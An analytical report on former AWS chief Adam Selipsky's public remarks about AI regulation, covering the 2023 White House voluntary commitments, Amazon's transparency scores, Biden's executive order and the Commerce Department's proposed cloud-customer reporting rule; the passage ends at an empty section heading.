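# Adam Selipsky's public comments on AI regulation and government oversight

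## Selipsky's role at Amazon and the record of his comments

Adam Selipsky ran Amazon Web Services (AWS) from 2021 to June 2024. AWS is the Amazon business that rents computing power, storage and AI services to other organisations. It is the largest cloud provider. Axios' *Amazon Web Services CEO Adam Selipsky spreads his AI bets* (2023) put its share of the cloud market at 32%, against 22% for Microsoft and 11% for Google. Selipsky now heads Helix Digital Infrastructure, a data-centre company that the investment firm KKR created in 2026.

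Selipsky was in charge of AWS when ChatGPT was released and when governments first tried to write rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. Reporters asked him about those rules a few times. His views on them are known only from short answers, mostly in interviews about Amazon's business.

### Career

Selipsky joined AWS in 2005, a year before it earned any revenue, according to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. He ran its marketing, sales and support until 2016, when he left to become chief executive of Tableau, a data-analytics company. He led Tableau through its $15.7 billion sale to Salesforce. His background is therefore in business rather than AI engineering or policy, though his KKR biography lists a Harvard degree in government.

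Selipsky returned to Amazon in 2021 to run AWS. He replaced Andy Jassy, who had succeeded Jeff Bezos as Amazon's chief executive. Selipsky and Jassy had worked in nearby offices for eleven years, and Selipsky now reported to him. When Selipsky talked about regulation, he spoke as the head of Amazon's most profitable division and usually said "we".

Del Rey (2024) reported Selipsky's departure on 14 May 2024 in *Amazon AWS CEO Adam Selipsky is out*. Matt Garman, whom Selipsky had hired in 2006 as the first AWS product manager, took over in June. Selipsky told GeekWire in his exit interview that AWS revenue had grown 85% in three years and was running at more than $100 billion a year.

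### What AWS had at stake in AI rules

AWS earns money from AI at several points, and a law could reach it through any of them.

AWS rents out computing power. Training a foundation model (a large AI model that learns from broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks) takes many specialised chips, and most companies that want to train one would rather rent the chips than buy them. AWS offers Nvidia's chips and two of its own designs, Trainium for training models and Inferentia for running finished ones. Selipsky discussed this business at length with Nilay Patel in the summer of 2023, in *There's no AI without the cloud, says AWS CEO Adam Selipsky*, an episode of The Verge's Decoder podcast. He named Anthropic, Stability AI and Hugging Face among the model developers who would need cheaper chips.

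AWS also sells access to other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock, where customers pick a model from a list and send it requests through a common interface. By late November 2023 the list included models from Anthropic, Cohere, Stability AI, AI21 and Meta, Selipsky told SiliconANGLE (*Exclusive Q&A*, 2023). The model runs inside the customer's own isolated part of the AWS network, which Selipsky promoted as a security feature. Customers who want more control can use SageMaker, an older AWS service, to run a model such as Meta's Llama themselves.

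AWS also trains its own models, under the name Titan, so Amazon is a model developer too. According to Axios, AWS believed that most of its customers would choose other companies' models.

That expectation helps show where Amazon's interest lay. A legal duty on whoever trains a model would reach Amazon directly only through Titan, while a duty on whoever hosts a model could reach its rental business and everything on the Bedrock list. The cloud unit was earning more than 70% of Amazon's operating profit, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Web Services CEO says AI will 'be used for tremendous good'*. AWS therefore had a commercial reason to prefer that responsibility sit with developers, though this doesn't make the preference wrong.

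On 25 September 2023 Amazon said that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023) reported that, in exchange, Anthropic would move most of its software to AWS data centres and train its models on Amazon's chips. Selipsky later said that the first instalment was $1.25 billion, with an option to invest up to the full $4 billion. The arrangement was not exclusive, and Google was also an investor, but Selipsky told the Associated Press in December that most of Anthropic's work would run on AWS.

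After that deal, strict requirements for developers of the most capable models would also have applied to a company that Amazon had invested in and that was both its supplier and a very large customer. Selipsky gave his Decoder interview before Amazon announced the investment, and his interviews with Fox Business, the Associated Press and Wired afterward.

### The White House pledges of July 2023

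Selipsky entered the public discussion of AI policy through a meeting between President Biden and seven companies on 21 July 2023. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists Selipsky as Amazon's representative. Anthropic and Inflection AI sent their chief executives, Google and Meta their heads of global affairs, and Microsoft and OpenAI their presidents.

The companies had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. Amazon published a list of eight, which come to the following in plainer words:

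- Test models for misuse, harm to society and national security dangers, such as biological and cyber threats, using both staff and outsiders who try to make the model misbehave ("red-teaming").
- Share information with other companies and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
- Give users a way to tell whether audio or images came from an AI system, for example by watermarking.
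- Spend money on protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and from insiders.
- Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.
- Publish what a model can do, where it falls short and which uses suit it.
- Give priority to research on the risks AI poses to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
- Build advanced AI that helps with society's greatest problems.

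These promises differ a lot in how much they require of a company. An outsider can check whether a company has published a model's limitations, but the last promise seems nearly impossible to break.

The commitments were also narrow in scope. By Amazon's account, they applied to future generative models "overall more powerful than any currently released foundation models". Read literally, they would not cover Amazon's next Titan model if it only matched the most powerful model that any company had released by July 2023.

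The pledges also had no enforcement mechanism. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, noted that some of them called for third-party oversight without saying who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. The administration called the agreement "only the first step" and presented it as a stopgap while it pressed Congress for legislation. James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, doubted that it would bind anyone, given how technology companies had treated earlier voluntary pledges. Microsoft went further than the joint commitments when its president, Brad Smith, said the same day that the company would support a licensing regime for highly capable models. In its statement, Amazon welcomed the commitments and promised to keep working with policymakers, but did not call for legislation.

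Nearly every pledge on the list is about how a developer handles its own models or research, and none commits a cloud provider to examining the models its customers bring. Amazon signed as a company that builds AI, and the pledges did not cover its much larger role, through AWS, as a host.

Eight weeks later, on 14 September 2023, AWS hosted reporters at its Seattle headquarters for a day about generative AI. Several veteran journalists and AWS's own press staff thought it was the first event of its kind, according to Runtime's *ST and AWS's new chip; VAST Data is ready to stream*. Selipsky closed the day with a press conference. He told Axios that he would not give a timeline for delivering on the White House commitments, but said of safety and security standards, "We're not waiting for anyone". The two remarks are compatible, but they gave outsiders no date by which to judge AWS's progress,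 and the pledges did not require him to give one.

### The Homeland Security board

In spring 2024, Selipsky joined the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security announced on 26 April. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for the board. According to the department's release, which appears in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), the board would advise the secretary, operators of critical infrastructure and the wider public on using AI safely in services such as transport. Biometric Update counted 22 members, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

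Help Net Security's *DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board to protect critical infrastructure* reproduced a statement released under Selipsky's name with the announcement. The statement ranks AWS among the world's "leading developers and deployers of AI tools and services". Amazon had described itself in the same words in its White House statement nine months earlier, and both statements include a promise of continued collaboration with policymakers. The later statement is good evidence of Amazon's corporate position, but much weaker evidence of how Selipsky himself would have put things. His departure from AWS became public less than three weeks after the announcement.

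### The dated record

The table below lists Selipsky's comments on AI rules or on working with government. The Decoder and Associated Press interviews are available as edited transcripts, so readers can see his answers alongside the questions. The Seattle and Fox Business material consists of quotations chosen by a reporter, with paraphrase around them. The table includes his speech at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference in Las Vegas, because part of it concerns responsible AI. *AWS CEO on Responsible AI* (2023), a report by the Indian news agency PTI, paraphrases him as calling for technology companies, policymakers, community groups and academics to work together.

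| Date | Outlet or occasion | Setting | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2023 | The Verge's Decoder podcast (Patel) | Long interview, edited transcript | AWS's business; the White House meeting; responsibility for AI models |
| 14 September 2023 | AWS press day, Seattle (Axios) | Press conference and reporters' questions | AWS's AI products; safety standards; the voluntary commitments |
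| October 2023 | Fox Business | Interview with Susan Li | AI regulation; political criticism of Amazon; AWS's growth |
| 28 November 2023 | re:Invent, Las Vegas (PTI) | Keynote speech | Responsible AI and cooperation with policymakers |
| December 2023 | Associated Press | Question-and-answer interview, edited transcript | Cloud spending; Anthropic; AI safeguards |
| 4 February 2024 | Wired | Interview | Generative AI and its regulation |
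| 26 April 2024 | Homeland Security board (Help Net Security) | Prepared statement | Joining the board |

The Fox Business article is undated, but it mentions the Anthropic deal of "late September" and Amazon earnings due "later on this month", so it was published in October.

Several other interviews from these years do not discuss AI regulation. SiliconANGLE's long interview of 27 November 2023, the day before the re:Invent keynote, covers chips, Bedrock, data and security. GeekWire's exit interview, published in June 2024, covers competition, the succession and whether generative AI had caught Amazon unprepared. The omission in the GeekWire interview is unfortunate, because by then he had attended the White House meeting and joined a federal board, and might have given his views on them.

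The table may be incomplete. Selipsky spoke on the main stage at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto, in June 2023. That month, Fortune (2023) reported his view that companies were only "three steps" into a 10-kilometre race in AI, a line he repeated for the next year. He also discussed the Anthropic investment on Bloomberg Television the day it was announced. He could well have commented on regulation in one of these appearances or in another television interview.

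### Since leaving AWS

KKR appointed Selipsky as a senior adviser on technology and AI strategy in September 2025, to work with its $179 billion business in infrastructure and other physical assets. In its announcement, KKR referred to his service on the federal AI board in the past tense and quoted him on power, data centres and connectivity.

Haranas (2026) reported on 11 June 2026, in *AWS’ Former CEO Launches New AI Infrastructure Startup Helix Digital*, that Selipsky had been appointed chief executive of Helix, which began with more than $10 billion of capital. The founding investors included Nvidia, the Kuwait Investment Authority and the power company Vistra. The Information's *The Two New Executives Steering KKR’s $10 Billion AI Infrastructure Bet* later described the first two senior hires under him.

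Helix offers large cloud providers like AWS, which Selipsky used to run, a single supplier for data centres, electricity and network connections. They usually negotiate for these separately. Business Chief's *Former AWS CEO Launches US$10bn AI Hyperscale Firm* quotes his complaint at the launch that this fragmentation was "slowing down the benefits of AI" for businesses, governments and citizens. He was criticising how the industry buys and builds, and did not blame regulators. His published remarks at KKR and Helix do not address rules for AI models, so the evidence for his views on those rules still comes from his last year at AWS.

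## His case for guardrails that do not stifle innovation

Selipsky wanted governments to regulate AI but warned them against stifling innovation. He made this argument in parts, across three interviews and a conference speech between August and December 2023.

### What he said

Selipsky made this case at greatest length in the Decoder interview. Patel asked whether he had ever "pumped the brakes" on AI tools, given the unsettled copyright questions about training data. Selipsky answered that AWS was not doing so but was working hard on the issues, and that "we cannot solve this ourselves". He said AWS controlled some of the work, such as training its own models, but not legislation, where he thought it should be one of several important voices. The American government and other national governments "need to lead on this", he said, and "the leading practitioners and the people building this"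 should be in the conversation. He added that AWS was already spending a lot of time with the administration, members of Congress and similar bodies in Europe.

In October, before Biden signed his executive order on AI, Selipsky told Fox Business that AI had "potential for misuse" and needed "appropriate guardrails and regulatory frameworks". He also said that its development was "going to be so incredible" and that policymakers "need to think appropriately about not stifling innovation". The article quotes these remarks in fragments, joined by its own wording. Readers can't tell how closely he linked the benefits to the warning about innovation, or what the interviewer had asked.

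The Federal Trade Commission and 17 states had recently sued Amazon, alleging that it used illegal tactics to keep a monopoly in online retail. Selipsky said of the general hostility to large technology companies that there would always be "a cross wind blowing of one kind or another". The suit concerned Amazon's retail business rather than AWS, and nothing in the article connects it to his remark about AI rules, but it gave the company he spoke for a new reason to dislike government intervention.

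In December Hadero of the Associated Press asked him how Amazon thought about safeguards. He replied, in *AWS Chief Talks AI, Amazon's Investment In Anthropic And Cloud Cost Cutting*, that many of the solutions would have to be "multilateral", by which he meant involving many kinds of organisation, including cloud companies, model developers such as Anthropic, governments and academia. He said this was why Amazon had been so active in forums at the White House and in the UK. According to PTI, he attended the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held in November.

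Selipsky's argument, in its strongest form, runs roughly as follows. Generative AI can do a great deal of good, but people can also misuse it. No company can deal with the misuse alone, because its own good conduct does not bind its competitors. Governments can bind every company, so they should lead, but they should consult the people who build AI, who understand it better than most legislators do. Because the possible benefits are so large, a badly chosen rule could prevent more good than harm. Selipsky did not spell out the points about competitors and technical knowledge, but his position needs something like them.

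### Which parts he supported

In his re:Invent keynote, Selipsky said that the capabilities that make generative AI promising for innovation "possibly increase potential for misuse", PTI reported. This seems right, since a model that writes persuasive emails for a shop can also write them for a fraudster. But he gave no example of misuse. The harms he discussed with Patel were mainly toxic output and hallucination, where a model presents made-up information as true, and these are faults in a product more than abuses by its users.

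Selipsky said little about government leadership beyond remarking that AWS could not solve the problem alone, which he called "intrinsically true". He didn't explain what governments could do that companies could not. He told Patel that governments would make decisions about models "of a certain size or complexity", and that maybe "frontier models", the most capable ones, needed independent testing. This is the most specific idea for regulation in any of the three interviews, though the "maybe" makes it hard to call an endorsement.

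His claim for the industry was fairly modest, since joining the conversation is less than helping to write the rules. He didn't say why builders should be included, although expertise is the obvious reason. He also didn't address the obvious risk that companies will use their access to weaken rules that would cost them money.

Selipsky's warning about stifling innovation is the least supported part of his statement and the most important, because it is the only part that gives legislators a reason to hold back. According to the Fox Business article, he based the warning on the size of AI's benefits. Large benefits make a bad rule more harmful, but they don't show that any particular rule is bad. Selipsky named no bill, agency or requirement that he thought would stifle innovation, and he didn't say how to tell an "appropriate" guardrail from an inappropriate one. His statement was so general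 that people who disagreed about every actual proposal in 2023 could all have accepted it.

### Guardrails as law and Guardrails as a product

In his keynote on 28 November 2023, Selipsky announced Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, a filter that checks what users type into an AI application and what the model returns. In this case, "guardrails" referred to a product rather than to government regulation.

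AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock helps implement safeguards customized to your use cases* explains how Guardrails worked at launch. Customers described forbidden topics in plain language. A bank, for example, could forbid its online assistant to give investment advice. Customers also chose how strictly to filter hate, insults, sexual content and violence, and could monitor violations. Guardrails worked with every large language model on Bedrock, including those from Anthropic and Meta, and added to any protections the models' developers had built in.

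The customer makes all of these choices. AWS's *Safeguard generative AI applications with Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2023) describes the safeguards as based on customers' own "use cases and responsible AI policies". An optional filter can't set a minimum for companies that would rather not have a policy, as a law would. AWS first offered the product only in a limited preview. When AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock is generally available* (2024) appeared the following April, customers could also block chosen words and personal information, but the filter supported only English and ran in two American cloud regions.

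According to CRN's *AWS' New AI Security 'A Huge Confidence Boost' For GenAI Customer Adoption* (2023), Selipsky recalled meeting Biden and making the voluntary commitments, said "We've been working hard here", and immediately announced the filter. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that the "easiest way" to avoid harmful outcomes was to limit what models can do. The commitments are mostly about other things, such as testing models for national security dangers, though someone in the audience could easily have taken the filter for AWS's response to the White House.

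Some of his remarks suggest he thought law was still needed alongside products like this, and he did not say otherwise. On Decoder he described Amazon's service cards, short documents for customers that describe a model's purpose, its limitations and, at a high level, its training data. He hoped to have one for every model on Bedrock. But he told Patel that the cards were only "a step" and would not solve the transparency problem, and he called for national leadership in the same answer. He also discussed service cards with Hadero, and then the need to collaborate with governments.

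Selipsky offered company measures as a complement to law, but he never said what a law should contain, though he could say what goes into a service card. Until governments decided what to require, the public would have to rely on the companies' own measures.

### How Amazon did on its own promises

At a press day in Seattle in September 2023, Selipsky said AWS was "not waiting for anyone" but gave no timeline for the voluntary commitments. He told reporters that AWS was taking "more care than a lot of others have taken" in developing models, according to Axios.

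The following month, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Amazon came last with 12 points, against an average of 37. Its Titan Text model scored zero on the 32 questions about the data, labour, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and zero on risks. Titan was very new, and a company can be careful without being open. But Selipsky had compared AWS favourably with its rivals, and AWS disclosed less for outsiders to check than any of the other nine companies.

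Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether companies had kept the commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the White House text. The team looked for evidence that 16 signatories had done what each phrase described, using only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two authors each scored every company independently. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

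Amazon satisfied 20 of the 30 indicators, or 66.7%, the same as Meta. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The table shows the share of indicators that Amazon satisfied under each commitment.

| Commitment | Amazon | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 33% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 33% | 23% |
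| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 50% | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 86% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 33% | 35% |

Amazon did best on promises to publish something or join something. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it shared non-public information with government, which only OpenAI and Anthropic did. Amazon's apparent failure to share fits poorly with Selipsky's call for collaboration. They also found no programme at Amazon for detecting insider threats to its models.

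Amazon's zero for external red-teaming looks doubtful. The researchers said they found no evidence of it, but elsewhere in Amazon's scores they cite a technical report in which Amazon describes using external red-teaming, though without giving the results. Some of the points Amazon did receive are also questionable. For example, it received one for watermarking audio because its Nova models did not produce audio.

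The score could therefore be too low, because Amazon may do things that it doesn't publish, and only one of the commitments required it to publish anything. It could also be too high. Nine of the 20 points cite Amazon's own account, published in 2024, of its conduct under the commitments, which Wang and colleagues had to take on trust. They could not show whether signing had changed anyone's behaviour.

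The score also only partly reflects Selipsky's time in charge, because it rests largely on Nova, which Amazon introduced after he left. Two of the information-sharing points come from Amazon's membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group it joined in May 2024, the month his departure became public.

His service cards did help Amazon in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which gave the company points for reporting a model's limitations and appropriate uses because the Nova cards describe them. Amazon was much less open about training data, which Selipsky had said the cards would cover at a high level. The index gave it 17% for disclosing how it acquired its data and nothing for disclosing the data's size or composition. Amazon's total was 39 out of 100, close to the average of 41.

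Amazon had clearly improved since 2023, and outside pressure seems to have been part of the reason developers in general became more open. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers to submit reports instead of searching for the information themselves, and the average score rose from 37 to 58 in six months. The average then fell in 2025, probably in part because the questions were harder, but Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to close many of the remaining gaps. Klyman and Bommasani worked on all four studies, so the findings come from one overlapping group with a strong interest in transparency. Even so, the findings give little support to the idea that companies will do enough if governments do not intervene.

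### Whose interest the warning serves

Critics had objected to the innovation argument before Selipsky presented it to Fox Business. Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'*, reported that every executive at a closed Senate forum on AI that September had raised a hand when asked whether government needed to regulate AI. Afterward, investors and executives warned that regulation would choke the industry and help China. Lazzaro argued that they had a vested interest in letting AI develop freely, and that they had long treated lost innovation as the worst possible outcome while AI was already harming people, for example through biased policing tools.

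Lazzaro does not mention Selipsky, whose position was milder than most in the article. Selipsky asked for regulatory frameworks, while the venture capitalists Lazzaro describes laughed at the idea. But the objection applies to Selipsky in one respect, because a warning that names no specific rule can be used against any rule, which suits a company that would have to comply with whatever lawmakers chose.

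Amazon's interest is less clear than this suggests. Lazzaro also reports the investor Elad Gil's argument that regulation would favour large incumbents, presumably because they can afford to comply. If Gil is right, Amazon might gain from strict rules as a model developer but lose as a cloud provider if the rules hurt the smaller developers among its customers and suppliers. Selipsky's warning could also be correct even if it serves Amazon's interest.

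The best reply on Selipsky's behalf is that early rules can lock in the wrong targets and burden small firms. He didn't make this argument in the interviews, but one of his remarks could support it. He told Patel that generative AI was at "day 0.1", with far more unknown than known. He was explaining why customers should be able to choose among models, but people drafting laws face the same uncertainty.

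There is decent evidence that early targets go out of date. Wang and colleagues point out that within two months, the White House changed the scope of the voluntary commitments from models that beat the whole industry's best to models that beat the signing company's own best. Of the 100 questions that specialists wrote for the transparency index in 2023, Wan and colleagues kept only nine unchanged in 2025, and 55 questions in the new set were completely new. They added questions about synthetic training data, for instance, and tightened others that had rewarded useless answers. A law that included the 2023 questions would soon have needed rewriting.

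This is a better argument for rules that a regulator can update than for no rules, since the researchers revised their index and continued their work.

The evidence on small firms is mixed. Two companies that Bommasani and colleagues list as startups, AI21 Labs and Writer, finished in the top three of the 2025 index, well ahead of Amazon, Google and Meta. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66. Developers had about four weeks to prepare their reports, with extensions of up to two more. A small company can evidently disclose this much, at least if it wants to. But only seven of the 23 developers that Wan and colleagues approached agreed to submit a report, and one that declined said its team was too busy.

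The voluntary commitments ask for more than disclosure, and smaller companies did worse on them. Stability AI and Inflection each scored 36.7% and Cohere 43.4%, while the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, took the top six places. This could mean that security programmes and red-teaming are expensive for a small developer, which would support the reply. But Apple, which could afford any of these measures, came last, and Wang and colleagues measured what companies published rather than what compliance cost them.

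## What a cloud company should answer for, and the Biden executive order

Selipsky was vague about what AI laws should require, but clearer about who should be responsible. On Decoder, he said model developers should answer for their models. Governments would decide how much of that responsibility to write into law, and customers would need enough information about a model to judge whether to use it. AWS would answer for the models it trained and enforce its own rules about how customers used its services.

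### The exchange about Llama

This came up when Patel asked about Llama, which Meta had just released for anyone to download. Selipsky said customers had been able to run it through SageMaker since the day Meta announced it. Patel asked whether AWS had checked that Llama didn't hallucinate more than other models. "We can't do that," Selipsky answered. "We don't own that model." He said AWS would not refuse customers who wanted Llama and would not "become the world experts" in it. He added that AWS could not police the world's models and would not want to.

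"Couldn't" is doubtful in Llama's case, because anyone with a copy of the model could have measured how often it made things up. AWS could not realistically have tested every model its customers brought or built, but it could have tested the few in its own catalogue. For those, "wouldn't want to" is the more accurate explanation. Selipsky's division is least clear for these models, because AWS does not build them but does choose, host and earn money from them.

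Patel then suggested that governments might enforce AI laws through companies like AWS. A government could hardly control what people run on a MacBook, he said, but it could tell a cloud provider not to allow something at scale. Selipsky replied that AWS already enforced an acceptable use policy that covered AI. If the policy needed to change for AI, he said, "we'll change it tomorrow". He thought AI had unique characteristics but was "not intrinsically different" from other uses of the cloud.

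This only partly answers the question, which was about law, because AWS writes its own acceptable use policy and decides when a customer has broken it. Still, Selipsky accepted some policing, as long as it concerned what customers did and not which models they used. That distinction makes sense for many harms, since someone who runs a fraud from AWS's servers is breaking the rules whatever model they use. It is less helpful for training, because a developer training a dangerous model may not have harmed anyone yet, so there may be no misconduct for AWS to notice.

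In Seattle that September, he told reporters that governments and other bodies should decide how to regulate both the making and the use of models, according to Runtime's *Adam Selipsky on AI, M&A, and H2O*. He said no single company, including Amazon, would decide whether the world used open-source models. "We don't have that power, and we wouldn't want to," he added.

He was right about models that developers have already released. If AWS had refused to host Llama, customers could have run it on their own machines or rented servers from a competitor. But training a very large new model takes a huge number of chips in one place. Few companies can supply them, so a provider has much more influence at that stage. The government became interested in that stage too.

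### What Biden's order required

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) contains two main reporting duties that concerned AWS, one for developers and one for cloud providers.

Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the government on an ongoing basis. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training process and the finished model's weights, who owned the weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

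In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden said he would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. The order's reporting section was weaker. It required companies to send in their test results, but not to get the government's approval before releasing a model.

This duty matched Selipsky's view that developers should be responsible. It could have applied to Amazon if a Titan model was large enough, and to Anthropic, which trained on AWS.

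The second duty was harder to fit into his scheme. Biden directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The provisional test again used 10^26 operations, but also required the training to take place on a cluster of closely connected machines able to perform 10^20 operations per second. It did not set a lower threshold for biological models. Cloud providers would not have to report anything under this duty until Commerce finished the regulations.

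Owners of clusters that large also had to report each cluster's location and computing power, regardless of who was using it. AWS could have had to report as an owner even if no foreign customer came near the threshold.

A common estimate for the computation in a training run is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

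6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

This run would be just over the threshold. A run with 16.6 trillion tokens would use about 9.96 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and the two models would probably be almost equally capable. A regulator can use the threshold to decide which runs to ask about, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

### A foreign customer's training run

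On 29 January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposed rule, which combined the training reports with identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The identity checks came from a separate January 2021 order about hackers who rent American servers. Commerce planned to publish its own technical criteria for the models later.

Suppose a French company wanted to train the model in the example above on AWS, and Commerce had kept the provisional criteria. Under the proposal:

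1. AWS would collect the company's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. Because the company is foreign, AWS would also have to verify its identity and that of its beneficial owners, the people who own at least 25% of it or have substantial control over it.
2. The company would sign a contract for the training run. AWS would have to report once it had "knowledge" of a run that could cross the threshold. A strong suspicion would count, and AWS could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts.
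3. AWS would have 15 calendar days to send Commerce the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates and the type of chip. It would also have to describe how the customer protected its model weights, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years.
4. Commerce could ask for more information about national security risks, and AWS would have another 15 days to reply.

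If the company had bought its computing power through a foreign reseller, the reseller would report to AWS, which would pass the report on. AWS would have to suspend a reseller that repeatedly failed to comply. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger. Wilful violations could lead to criminal charges.

Commerce also gave the example of an American company that invests in a foreign developer partly through cloud credits and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train a model above the threshold. The company would have to report that as well. Amazon's investment in Anthropic would not have required a report, because Anthropic is American, but a similar deal with a foreign developer could have.

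The rule would not have required AWS to test the French company's model, judge whether it was safe or wait for permission before training began. Commerce could separately restrict accounts it linked to malicious cyber activity, but the reporting duty itself required much less than policing the world's models. Selipsky's objection on Decoder is therefore little help in judging whether this rule was reasonable.

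### "With good intentions"

Selipsky is not known to have commented on the order by name. On the day Biden signed it, an unnamed Amazon spokesperson said that the company "supports the safe, secure, and responsible development of AI technology" and would help customers implement the order, according to Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*. The statement did not mention either reporting duty. A video of Selipsky saying that AI needs guardrails appears above the article, but it comes from an interview he gave before the signing.

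Selipsky came closest to addressing the order in Wired on 4 February 2024, six days after Commerce published its proposal. He said that organisations "with good intentions" should not be slowed down for national security reasons, and that data sovereignty matters to customers. Data sovereignty is the idea that data should stay under the control and laws of the customer's own country. Wired placed the remarks next to its account of the order, but his quoted words don't refer to the order or the proposal, and he may have had other restrictions in mind.

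A cloud provider can't see its customers' intentions, so the remark about good intentions is hard to apply, though it is easy to accept as a general principle. The provider can see who a customer is and some of what the customer does, but a bad actor training a model will look much like anyone else training one. Without identity checks, AWS would know even less, and it would have little reason to doubt a foreign government's front company that described itself as a medical research start-up.

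A customer's identity is also weak evidence of what they intend to do. The proposal would have treated a French university and a hostile state's front company alike, at least until officials read the reports. But reporting a training run need not slow it down much. If Selipsky was worried about delays, the identity checks were a better reason for concern, because they could delay the opening of ordinary accounts unrelated to AI.

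### What AWS can see of a training run

AWS knows which chips a customer rents, how many, for how long and in which data centre, so it can work out the most computation the customer could have done. For example, a customer who rents a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second for 30 days can do at most about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. A training run that uses 40% of that capacity, or about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, is over the threshold, while one that uses 35%, or about 0.91 × 10^26, is under it.

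Rental records don't show whether a customer is training one large model, training several smaller ones or running a finished model for millions of users. AWS could probably narrow this down with data on how heavily the chips are used. The records don't show the training data either. A customer could also divide its work between providers, each of which would see only part of it.

Eleven trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the US Chamber of Commerce, raised a version of this problem in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024). They argued that the proposal was "not practically implementable" because cloud providers don't readily have information about their customers' training or cybersecurity practices.

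This is a fair objection to part of the report, since AWS has no obvious way of knowing whether someone stole a customer's model weights three years ago. It is much weaker against reporting the type of chip, which AWS supplies, or the number of operations, which Commerce wanted only as an estimate. AWS could ask the customer about the rest and make a truthful answer a condition of the contract. Customers could lie, but someone who rented enough chips for a 10^26 run and claimed to be training a tiny model would be easy to catch. None of this requires AWS to read the customer's data.

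### Cloud providers as a checkpoint

The case for making cloud providers report is mostly practical. There are few of them. The Department of Commerce counted about 25 core providers that the rule would affect. Its upper estimate of 1,837 included every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which it expected to fall outside the rule. Computing power is also easier to measure than a model's abilities, especially before the model exists. And when a foreign developer trains a model on American machines, the cloud provider may be the only company involved that the US government can easily compel to report.

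The case against rests on privacy, cost, lost business and doubts about whether the checks would work.

In its own, longer comments, CCIA (2024) pointed out that a provider can't identify its foreign customers without finding out who all its customers are. Commerce proposed to collect basic details from everyone but verify only foreign customers, so CCIA's point held for collection. CCIA also argued that foreign governments might copy the rule and use it against dissidents and journalists, and that the collection could conflict with European privacy law. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* similarly warns that large stores of personal data would attract government demands and hackers.

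Commerce estimated that designing an identity-checking programme would take 80 hours of a manager's time, worth $9,440, with additional costs each year to run it. The design estimate seems implausibly low for a company with as many customers as AWS. CCIA warned that the expense would lead providers to withdraw free security services that small businesses and charities rely on.

CCIA also argued that criminals would get round the checks with stolen identities. This is persuasive for a hacker who needs a cheap server for a week, but less so for a company that wants to train one of the world's largest models, because it has to negotiate for scarce chips and pay an enormous bill. A front company could still hide its real owner, but it could not stay as anonymous as someone with a stolen credit card.

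The joint letter's signatories feared that international customers would assume American providers were collecting personal data for the police and stop trusting them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the government's aim but made a similar prediction about competitiveness in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). Selipsky's remark about data sovereignty points to the same commercial worry. Customers could well have reacted this way, but neither the joint letter nor CCIA's comments contains an estimate of how many would leave. Ordinary business customers were probably more likely to leave than the few that needed a 10^26 run, because those few had fewer alternative providers.

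Most of these objections are to checking the identity of every foreign customer, and they are much less persuasive against a requirement to report a few enormous training runs. Commerce weakened its case by putting both requirements in the same proposal.

### What Amazon told Commerce

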